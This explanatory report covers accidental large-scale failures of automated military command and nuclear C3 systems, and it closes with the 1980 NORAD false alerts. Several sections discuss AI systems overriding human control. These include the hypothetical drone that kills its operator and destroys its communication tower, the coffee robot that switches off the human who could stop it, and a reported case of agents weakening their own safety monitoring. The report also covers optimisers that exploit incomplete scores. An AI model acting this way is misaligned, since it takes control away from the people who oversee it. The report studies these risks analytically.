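# Unintended Large-Scale Failures of Automated Military Command, Control and Communications Systems

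## What these systems do and what counts as an unintended failure

Command, control and communications, or C3, consists of the people, procedures, computers and communication links a military uses to learn what is happening, decide what to do and send orders. An ambulance service works the same way on a smaller scale, with callers reporting emergencies, a dispatcher deciding how to respond and a radio carrying the instruction to a crew. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the part of C3 that warns of nuclear attack and carries decisions about nuclear weapons.

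Most public information about NC3 concerns the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) groups them into sensors, command posts, the communications that join them, and the forces that receive the orders. In the late 1950s, a network called SAGE already used computers to connect the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Later programmes added systems piece by piece, and the result is hard to understand, even for the commanders in charge. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, told Congress that he had not once lost contact with those forces in 27 months, but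 that he could not effectively explain why. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) pairs this remark with a similar admission by an earlier commander.

### From sensor to order

Suppose a missile is launched from a silo in Russia. Within minutes, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its engine and sends the reading to a ground centre. Software there compares the reading with the known signature of a launch and, if the heat or the flight path passes a preset threshold, issues an alert without waiting for a person. This step, called threat classification, sorts a signal into a category such as "missile" or "harmless". Ground radars at sites including Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the object. Other software combines the radar track with the satellite detection, which is called data fusion, and calculates where and when each warhead will land. *Nuclear Command,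 Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes these steps and notes that analysts check the output, but that software does much of the calculation because the flight time is short.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the same path into four steps: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. At the warning step, operators study automated displays and speak to the sensor sites to check whether the data are sound. At the assessment step, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, uses judgement as well as the data to assess how likely it is that an attack on North America is under way.

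Under a safeguard on this path called dual phenomenology, two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, should agree. Published accounts differ on the step at which it applies. According to Saltini and colleagues, no alert goes out until two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense describes the two sources as part of the later assessment, which would allow an alarm from one source to prompt people to act before then.

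The assessment goes by emergency conference to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts therefore give the president less than ten minutes to decide. Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Planning software in the command centres shows options and their consequences. The president may choose a prepared plan or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for another. He then proves his identity with codes from a card he carries.

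After the decision, software again does much of the work. A pre-programmed system composes the emergency action message, the coded order to the forces. Message routing selects the path and recipient and sends the message over land lines, satellites, relay aircraft and the very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Aboard ships and submarines, a network named CANES can pass new targeting data to the right onboard system without anyone copying it by hand. Network management keeps the communication paths working. Hayes notes that in newer systems, software switches traffic to a backup when a link fails. The receiving crew decodes and authenticates the message and, where the weapon has an electronic lock, enters the code that opens it.

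### Software that proposes and software that optimises

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes actions while a person formally decides. Satellite navigation in a car is an example, because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to follow it. It uses an optimiser, a procedure that searches for the option with the highest score on a stated measure, called the objective. For most drivers the objective is the shortest journey time, so the quickest route scores highest. A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score, such as "no toll roads". The optimiser does not account for anything that the objective and the constraints leave out. If they leave out the school on a narrow lane, it can route drivers past the school to save four minutes.

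Nuclear planners have a score of this kind. The Department of Defense calls it damage expectancy (DE) and calculates it as a product:

DE = PA × PD, where PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

PD is the probability that a weapon which arrives and detonates does at least the required damage. PA, the probability of arrival, is the product of the weapon's reliability (WSR), its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch (PLS) and its chance of penetrating the defences (PTP). Planners must also carry out "preclusion analyses", which limit how close a strike may fall to civilians and friendly forces. The Department describes a staff process in which people propose targets and match weapons to them. But because damage expectancy ranks plans, software could use it as an objective as readily as a staff officer could. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools that continuously generate and re-rank strike options,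 with commanders approving the result.

Hayes found an omission in this score when he studied a 2020 STRATCOM instruction on weapons testing, which his institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. STRATCOM measures the probability that a crew will receive a valid order and carry it out in time, but it uses the figure to spot deficiencies and leaves it out of the probability of arrival. In Hayes's example, a missile has a 0.90 chance of working and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving and acting on the order, so the combined chance is 0.765. A planner who ranked options by damage expectancy alone would not see whether an option depended on a sturdy radio link or a fragile one.

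### Always and never

Nuclear command has to meet two demands. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never* recounts that after the Second World War, American policymakers wanted weapons that would always work if called upon and would never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order that binds the people who build and maintain American warheads, keeps both demands. It defines "use control" as whatever ensures timely authorised use while preventing or delaying unauthorised detonation.

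A more sensitive hotel fire alarm catches more fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast. The rule for combining two detectors creates the same trade-off. Suppose that two independent sensors each have a 1 per cent chance of missing a real attack and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on a quiet day (the figures are illustrative). If an alert requires both sensors, as under dual phenomenology, the chance of a false alert falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one quiet day in 10,000, but the chance of missing a real attack rises to 1 − 0.99², or nearly 2 per cent. If either sensor is enough, the chance of a false alert is nearly 2 per cent and the chance of missing a real attack is one in 10,000.

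That calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. In a 1987 analysis, Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to err on the same day unless they shared a way of failing, in which case the system might defeat itself (summarised in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018). Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

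Procedures involve the same trade-off. Saltini and colleagues list the two-person rule, restricted launch codes and storage of warheads away from their missiles among the controls that prevent wrongful use. Each adds a step that can go wrong or take too long when a proper order is given. Aircraft on airborne alert, launch on warning and advance permission for lower commanders to fire are on the opposite side of their list. Advance permission allows a launch if contact with the president is lost, but it also increases the number of people who could act on a mistake. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate in this way early in a crisis.

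The sharpest dispute concerns the ability to launch within minutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) says time pressure makes it more likely that an uncertain president will fail to respond to a real attack, or that a president will respond to a false one. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study Congress required, recommended keeping the capability for deterrence but conceded that deciding under such pressure might increase the risk of miscalculation. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders reply that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. The two sides disagree largely about how a president would behave with ten minutes to decide. No president has yet faced that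 situation, and the record of past alarms cannot settle the question.

Some measures make accidents less likely and forces more effective. Chambers and colleagues give the example of warheads that produce no nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive goes off at a single point. Because a new control could instead weaken other safeguards, the Department of Energy requires its staff and contractors to check each one for such harm and to document the trade-off.

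### Outcomes, causes and scale

A failure in such a system can lose a true message, deliver a false one or cause a harmful action. A warning that arrives after the missiles counts as lost. STRATCOM monitors closely for lost messages. Under the instruction that Hayes analysed, the radio link between airborne launch-control aircraft and the missile silos is rated satisfactory at 99 per cent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 per cent. Connectivity does not measure whether messages are true, so a link that promptly carried a false order would still be rated satisfactory.

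A false message does no physical damage unless a person or a system acts on it. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, received an electronic warning of an American missile attack and told his superiors that he believed it was a computer error (Klare, 2020, *‘Skynet’ Revisited*). This incident and the false alerts at NORAD in June 1980 were near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher argues that the key risk AI brings to nuclear forces is inaccurate information entering the intelligence or command system.

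Missing messages can also be dangerous. Klare writes that the Soviet Perimeter system would alert launch officers, who already had authority to retaliate, if its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it received no signals from Moscow. In a design like that, a lost message can meet one of the two conditions for the alert. A system can also cause harm without any faulty messages, because a plan based on accurate data can still destroy something that its objective left out.

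Causes are a separate matter, because any of these outcomes can come about in several ways:

- **A broken part.** A smoke detector with a failed circuit sounds in an empty room, or stays quiet in a burning one.
- **A harmful interaction of working parts.** Two sound thermostats, one on the heating and one on the cooling, run against each other all night.
- **A badly chosen objective.** The navigation system that counts only minutes sends lorries past the school, and an engineer who inspected it would find no fault.
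- **An attack.** Somebody jams the radio or plants false data on purpose.

One accident can combine several of these failures, as when a broken part produces bad data and a working network spreads it. The distinction still matters for repair, because replacing a part fixes the smoke detector but not the thermostats.

This report does not cover attacks, but it does cover accidents that people mistake for attacks. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said an attack on NC3 equipment would be highly escalatory in a conflict. Many of the same satellites and links also serve conventional forces. If a warning satellite failed by chance during a war, officers at a command post could mistake the failure for the start of a nuclear strike.

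A failure is unintended when nobody who designed, operated or commanded the system wanted the result. It is large-scale when it disables a function on which many separate units or users depend, or makes that function produce false information, so that replacing one device or relieving one crew would not fix the problem. Deaths are neither necessary nor sufficient for a failure to count as large-scale. Unlike the loss of one radio, the loss of contact with a whole missile squadron is a large-scale failure even if nobody is harmed. Smaller accidents are still useful evidence of how the causes work.

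This report examines the claim that an ordinary optimiser, with no awareness of itself or anything else, could disrupt communications or infrastructure on a large scale merely by scoring well on a badly chosen objective. Klare acknowledges that no American plan for automation resembles the computers of *WarGames* or *The Terminator*, in which a machine with a mind of its own takes control of nuclear weapons and starts, or nearly starts, a war.

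## The drone that destroyed its own radio tower: the argument from ordinary optimisation

In May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a two-day conference in London on the future of air combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. He had worked on the software that takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. He warned against relying too much on AI and told a story about a drone, which the Society published in Robinson and Bridgewater's account of the event, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

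In the story, the Air Force was training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator made the final decision on every strike and sometimes refused. Each refusal deprived the drone of points, so it killed the operator. When the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

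The story spread quickly online, and within days an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). On 2 June the Society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and described the simulation as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. British fact-checker Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes the notice but does not identify who devised the thought experiment. Hamilton stood by the lesson, saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

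The story is therefore not evidence that any trained system has behaved this way, or of how often one would. A thought experiment can still show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, some of which are easy to miss here. Suppose (the figures are invented) that ten missile sites are worth 10 points each and the operator refuses three strikes. A drone that obeys scores 70. If the drone destroys the tower first, and its software treats silence as permission, it can strike all ten sites and score 100. A penalty of 1,000 points for killing the operator does not change this, because the operator is unharmed.

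If the weapon stays locked until a "yes" arrives, a drone that destroys the tower can strike nothing and scores 0, so it does better by obeying. The story works only if silence counts as permission, and Hamilton never specified which rule applied. Military designers have to choose one. American missile crews wait for an authenticated order, whereas silence from Moscow was one of the conditions for activating the Soviet Perimeter system.

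The drone would also have to learn that destroying the tower cuts the radio link. Software that learns by trial and error would have to attack the tower at least once during training, in a simulator that modelled both the tower and the effect of its loss on the link. A simulator meant to teach target recognition might include neither. Experts in defence and AI were "very sceptical" of the first reports, according to BBC coverage cited by Full Fact.

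### The argument in four premises

Without the drone, the argument has four premises:

1. The system searches its options for the one with the highest score.
2. The score omits something that people value.
3. Sacrificing that thing raises the score.
4. Nothing forbids the sacrifice.

If all four premises hold and the search is thorough, the system will choose a plan that sacrifices the thing people value. A less thorough search may miss that plan, so the conclusion becomes more likely as the search improves. The fourth premise covers both constraints inside the software and people or devices outside it that would block the plan.

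None of the premises involves consciousness, malice or a wish to survive. The first describes a calculation that a clerk could do with a pencil and a table of options. The second is about what the people who wrote the score left out. The third is a fact about the world, usually that two things draw on the same limited resource. The fourth is about safeguards. The difference between 70 points and 100 is enough to explain why the drone in Hamilton's account killed the operator, although the reason he gave, "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective", sounds like a motive.

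The premises do not establish how bad the result will be, which depends on what the score omits and how many people rely on it. They also do not show how often real systems meet all four conditions, which can only be settled with evidence about particular systems.

### A planner that cuts off the command link

Suppose that planning software divides 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) of radio capacity between sensor feeds and a command link. The software's score gives 1 point an hour for each Mbit/s of sensor data and nothing for the command link, which needs 10 Mbit/s to work at all. Commanders need the link in 1 hour out of 100, and not having it in that hour is equivalent to losing 5,000 points. Leaving the link out of the score resembles the omission that Hayes found in damage expectancy.

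The software gives all 100 Mbit/s to the sensors, for a score of 100. The expected loss from the missing link is 0.01 × 5,000, or 50 points an hour, so the plan's true value is 50. If the software reserved 10 Mbit/s for the link, the sensors would get 90, and that plan's score and true value would both be 90. The software chooses the first plan because it scores 10 points more, and its owners lose an average of 40 points an hour as a result.

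Whether the omission matters depends on how often commanders need the link. Let p be the probability that they need it in a given hour. The two plans are worth the same when

100 − 5,000p = 90, so p = 10 / 5,000 = 0.002.

The break-even probability is therefore 0.2 per cent, or one hour in 500. If commanders need the link less often than that, giving everything to the sensors is the better plan on average and the omission does no harm. A probability of 1 per cent is five times the break-even figure. The software makes the same choice in either case because its score does not include p.

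A short trial would probably not reveal the problem. In 99 hours out of 100, the sensor-only plan is 10 points better. If the hours are independent, the chance that commanders never need the link during a 24-hour trial is 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. Engineers would then see a steady gain and might well approve the software. A week-long trial would still have an 18 per cent chance of missing the problem.

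The engineers could instead add a constraint that the command link must always have at least 10 Mbit/s. This rules out every plan that scores more than 90, so the software chooses the plan that is truly best. Alternatively, they could subtract the expected loss from the score, but this works only if the estimate of p is good. An engineer who relied on quiet peacetime records might put p at 0.1 per cent. The software would then subtract only 5 points, and the sensor-only plan would still win by 95 to 90.

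The constraint does not depend on p, although it lowers the score by 10 points an hour even if commanders never use the link. But the figure of 10 Mbit/s has to be right. If the engineers wrongly believe that 8 is enough, the software will allocate exactly 8, because anything more would lower the score, and the link will fail whenever commanders need it. The plan will then score 92 but be worth 92 − 50 = 42, which is less than the 50 it would be worth with no constraint. A human planner might have left a margin, but an optimiser will leave one only if the score or the constraint includes it.

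### How general the result is

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and an increase in any of them makes people better off. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise indefinitely, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The software receives a proxy, a stand-in score that rises with J of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, where J is smaller than L. The software then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

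Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the software could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. In the bandwidth example, the omitted attribute is the capacity of the command link, and its minimum is zero.

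The proof does not depend on how much people value the omitted attribute, so the optimiser leaves a vital link with as few resources as a trivial one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad. In the break-even calculation, for example, cutting the link is the right choice if commanders need it less than one hour in 500.

The second theorem concerns much greater losses. It gives conditions under which continued optimisation eventually pushes people's true utility below any level one cares to name:

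- Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach that level is compact.) Diminishing returns help to make this true, because each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less than the last.
- At least one omitted attribute must have a floor low enough for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

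The bandwidth example does not meet the second condition, because capacity cannot fall below zero and the expected loss stops at 50 points an hour. A planner that controls one link can do only limited damage, however well it optimises, while one that controls every link in a force could do far more. The theorem therefore does not show that every incomplete score leads to disaster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only two of these in the score. True utility rises at first, then levels off and eventually falls below its starting point, whichever two they choose. The early rise creates the same difficulty as the 24-hour trial, because the people in charge see real improvement before the harm begins.

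This pattern has some experimental support. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on scores that a model learns from human preferences. As they optimised harder for the learned score, it kept rising, but true performance peaked and then declined. They measured "true" performance with a fixed model in place of human judges, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about deployed systems.

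Including every attribute in the score would not guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a condition under which disastrous proxies exist even though they depend on everything people value.

The risk also depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that judge a system only by outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any such objective produces a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. One example in the paper is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so the danger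 comes from a very capable agent that maximises a score based on outages and periodic tests.

Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting capability by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still produce valuable results. They note that most known cases of systems exploiting flaws in their scores have been benign. The catastrophes they describe require extraordinary ability, whereas software needs only arithmetic to cut off a command link if someone has put the link among its options.

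### Why a goal-directed system might resist interruption

The drone in Hamilton's story attacked the means of stopping it, rather than just neglecting something outside its score. The argument that an ordinary goal could lead to this predates the story. Omohundro (2009) made it with a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture given the previous year. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system was built. A robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so it would rate actions that allow someone to switch it off very low, and a sufficiently powerful robot would act to prevent them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this.

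The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot that fetches coffee. In an online exchange with other researchers, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

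If q is the chance that the human intervenes before the coffee arrives, and the robot would otherwise succeed, leaving the human alone gives an expected reward of 1 − q. Pressing the button gives 1, so the best policy is to press it whenever q is above zero. Russell stressed that the model contains no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper about when a machine would let people switch it off, likewise treats self-preservation as a step towards the original goal, so even a robot otherwise indifferent to its own existence would have a reason to preserve itself.

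Both examples need more than the four premises. The system must have an action that affects whether people can interrupt it, and it must calculate that interruption would lower its score. Hamilton's drone meets these conditions by assumption, but the bandwidth planner makes no predictions about interruption. The planner could still cut off its own operators if they happened to send their stop orders over the command link. This seems the more likely way for automated communications to fail, because the software can be much simpler.

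The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected in the debate that attacking people is risky because they would retaliate. In Russell's model, this adds a penalty c for pressing the button, so the robot should resist by pressing it only if q is greater than c. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout makes the related criticism that both sides should have debated how probable it is that seeking power would be the best policy.

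The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help many agents achieve their goals from the claim that those agents will pursue it. Such arguments tend to conflate the two. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His target is the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is far more than disabling a radio tower, but the distinction applies at the smaller scale too. An argument that a system will cut contact with its operators must show that doing so would raise its score, that its search would lead it to that option, and that nothing else in its design would outweigh the gain.

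Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. If an operator reaches for the off switch, the machine treats that as evidence that its plan is wrong. In the formal version, the machine's best policies include asking permission and letting people switch it off.

### Would engineers not add constraints?

The most natural reply is that competent engineers would forbid such plans. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared the worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to build them. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed that it would be odd to give a robot the ability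 to kill without priorities that ranked a life above a cup of coffee.

LeCun also mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in its app as a criterion. Russell replied that the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which was what LeCun had said only a fool would do. The example partly supports both of them, because engineers did find the fault and change the objective, as LeCun expected, but only after the system was in use on a very large scale.

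The objection largely succeeds for the command link itself. Anyone who designs a military radio planner will think of reserving capacity for orders, and the software can enforce that rule by rejecting every plan that breaks it. The objection is weaker for dependencies that nobody has written down. Suppose technicians have been using spare sensor capacity to repair equipment remotely. A constraint that protects the command link would not protect the capacity they use, and a better optimiser would leave less of it spare. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, can find some of these dependencies in advance.

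Hamilton's trainers also added a penalty as a safeguard, which protected the operator but left the tower as the next best target. Richard Mallah argued more generally in the debate that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that developers cannot perfectly translate their intentions into a formal objective and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it.

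Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two broader safeguards. The first is to require the software to leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Within their model, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but they concede that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for people to revise the score at regular intervals so that it always covers what matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the software does not waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react, and if people remain able to revise the score. The guarantee would not hold for a planner that works in seconds and can cut the link to its supervisors.

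Some newer systems receive their constraints as instructions in ordinary language. Such a system may break an instruction, whereas a conventional planner cannot break a coded limit in the same way. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) try to measure these violations in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They note that earlier tests mostly checked whether agents refused plainly harmful requests or completed complicated tasks, so an agent could do well on them and still break a rule to get a result.

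### Do modern language models not understand what people mean?

Today's language models generally do not take goals as literally as the coffee robot does. In an example of Russell's, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model available. It refused and explained that the goal was to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad concludes that it is easy to see how a goal could go badly wrong if engineers had to write it as a simple formula, but that one cannot assume an advanced system would receive its goals this way.

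This is a good reason to doubt the more extravagant versions of the story. A current language model asked to divide radio capacity would probably ask about the command link, or reserve some capacity for it without prompting. But a model can understand an intention and still not act on it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had considered whether to preserve safety monitoring, then taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A test of understanding might not reveal this kind of failure, because the agent recognises the relevant question but answers it wrongly.

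The objection also applies only to systems that contain a language model. Much of the automation in military communications consists of routing rules, schedulers and threshold tests, which have no representation of anyone's intentions. A combined system can have the same weakness if a language model turns an officer's request into a numerical objective and passes it to a conventional optimiser, because what the model understood about the request will affect the plan only if it is included in the objective.

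Thorstad accepts that some misspecified goals may arise and escape detection, but he doubts that the errors will be large enough to make a system disempower humanity. A much smaller flaw, such as one that disables communications for a few hours, could still meet this report's definition of a large-scale failure.

### Does real military planning have a single score?

Commanders weigh military advantage against the lives of their troops, the law, the views of allies and other concerns, and they rarely reduce these to one number. Thorstad similarly points out that agents in general have many goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. He also notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well described as maximising anything.

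Omohundro has a theoretical answer to this. If the chess robot should also play checkers, it needs some way to decide between the two games. A utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, provides one. He cites a theorem in economics that an agent must behave as if it were maximising a single utility function, or others can exploit its inconsistencies. He expects self-improving machines to remove those inconsistencies over time. His prediction is about advanced AI and would poorly describe a military headquarters, where officers have different priorities and settle their disagreements by argument or rank.

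But the four premises can apply to any task given to an optimiser, so they do not require a score for a whole campaign. Some tasks already have a score. Nuclear planners, for example, calculate damage expectancy. Robinson and Bridgewater describe Gamebreaker, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which paired a commercial wargame with AI to find the mix of forces that would win most efficiently. A speaker at the conference said that the AI had explored 200 quadrillion game states. Winning a wargame efficiently is a score that omits whatever the game does not model.

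A formula that combines several goals can still omit an important one. A planner could add points for sensor data, fuel savings and equipment life but leave out the command link. Separate programs that do not share a score can also cause harm through their interaction, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of 2010.

The objection is strongest where officers review the whole plan and can reject it for reasons that are not in any formula. An officer who saw that the command link had no capacity would probably send the plan back. This protection is weaker when the software reallocates capacity every few seconds, or when the officer sees only the total scores of 100 and 90.

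## The false missile warnings at NORAD in June 1980

Officers who can see the data behind a computer's conclusion are well placed to reject a wrong one. Duty officers at American command posts had such data in June 1980, when their displays twice in four days showed missiles heading for the United States. The satellites and radars that would have detected a real launch showed nothing. The alarms came from the failure of one cheap chip and involved no optimiser. The communications network otherwise worked properly, and it delivered the faulty output as a report of nuclear attack.

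### How a line test became a warning

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described four command posts that received missile warnings. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force, had its post in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

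Infrared satellites and ground radars supplied the data. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which looked for missiles launched from submarines, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD. These included the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), whose radars would be the first to detect missiles launched from Soviet territory. NORAD analysed all the data and sent its results to the other three posts. Officers at SAC could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD, but they had no direct BMEWS data.

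NORAD also needed to know that its lines to the other posts were working, since a broken line might otherwise go unnoticed until an attack. It therefore continuously sent a test message over them, in the same format as a real attack report but with zeros for the number of missiles. The test used the same circuits as a real warning, and only the digits distinguished the two.

The main computer analysed the sensor data, and a separate small computer, the communications multiplexer, assembled the results into a message for transmission. In 1980 one of the multiplexer's integrated circuits began replacing some of the zeros in the message with 2s. The position of the 2s and the command post that received them varied at random.

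Nobody at NORAD could see the false numbers going out to the other posts. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained this to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

The faulty chip explains most of the numbers officers saw, such as 2, 200, 220 and 2,020. It does not obviously explain 9,000 and 6, which contain digits other than 2 and 0. Engineers blamed the chip after an investigation that included four separate analyses ruling out tarnish on its pins. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The chip is still the best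 explanation, but it may be incomplete.

### 28 May, 3 June and 6 June

The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and, at nearly the same time, the display at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared after six seconds, before anyone could act on them, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer and set off a series of formal conference calls. The lowest level was a missile display conference, in which duty officers at the four posts compared their data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

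The official accounts give different clock times for the same events. Hart and Goldwater put the first false display at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern Daylight Time. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a chronology from NORAD's operations staff, puts it at 05:25, which is neither Eastern nor Greenwich time. The intervals between events agree more closely, so the table below gives times in minutes from the first false display at SAC.

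| Minute | Event on 3 June | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 | Department of Defense |
| 2 | SAC sounds its klaxon, which sends crews to their aircraft to start engines | Budura |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS | Department of Defense |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles | Department of Defense |
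| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference | Budura |
| 18 | The false numbers stop | Budura |
| 24 | The duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference | Budura |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off | Budura |
| 32 | The conference ends | Department of Defense |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert | Department of Defense |

SAC's display cleared soon after the klaxon, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the aircraft from which a president could command forces in a nuclear war taxied into take-off position. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's display, and the senior watch officer held the aircraft there, according to a fact sheet that Zbigniew Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the defense secretary. Shortly after the first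 conference began, the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly hit their targets.

The decision to convene a threat assessment conference is hard to understand. Hart and Goldwater write that all the command posts were already convinced the data were false, and that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically started preparations for an attack, which put another aircraft in the air for several hours.

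The accounts also disagree about when NORAD ruled out an attack. In the senators' version, SAC telephoned NORAD shortly after the first display, and the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. In Budura's chronology, NORAD judged the data false about a minute after the first conference began, but issued its formal "no" only after the aircraft had left. Both versions could be right if the senators meant the earlier judgement. Bartholomew (1980) gave the shortest estimate of the alarm's length, telling the secretary of state in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* that each June alarm lasted "about three minutes". That cannot be the length of the whole incident, but it may be the time officers needed to recognise the error, which Brown (1980) put at two to three minutes in *False Missile Alerts*.

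NORAD did not yet know what had caused the error. Technicians installed software to catch a repeat of it and returned the computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, and the new software failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's display showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020.

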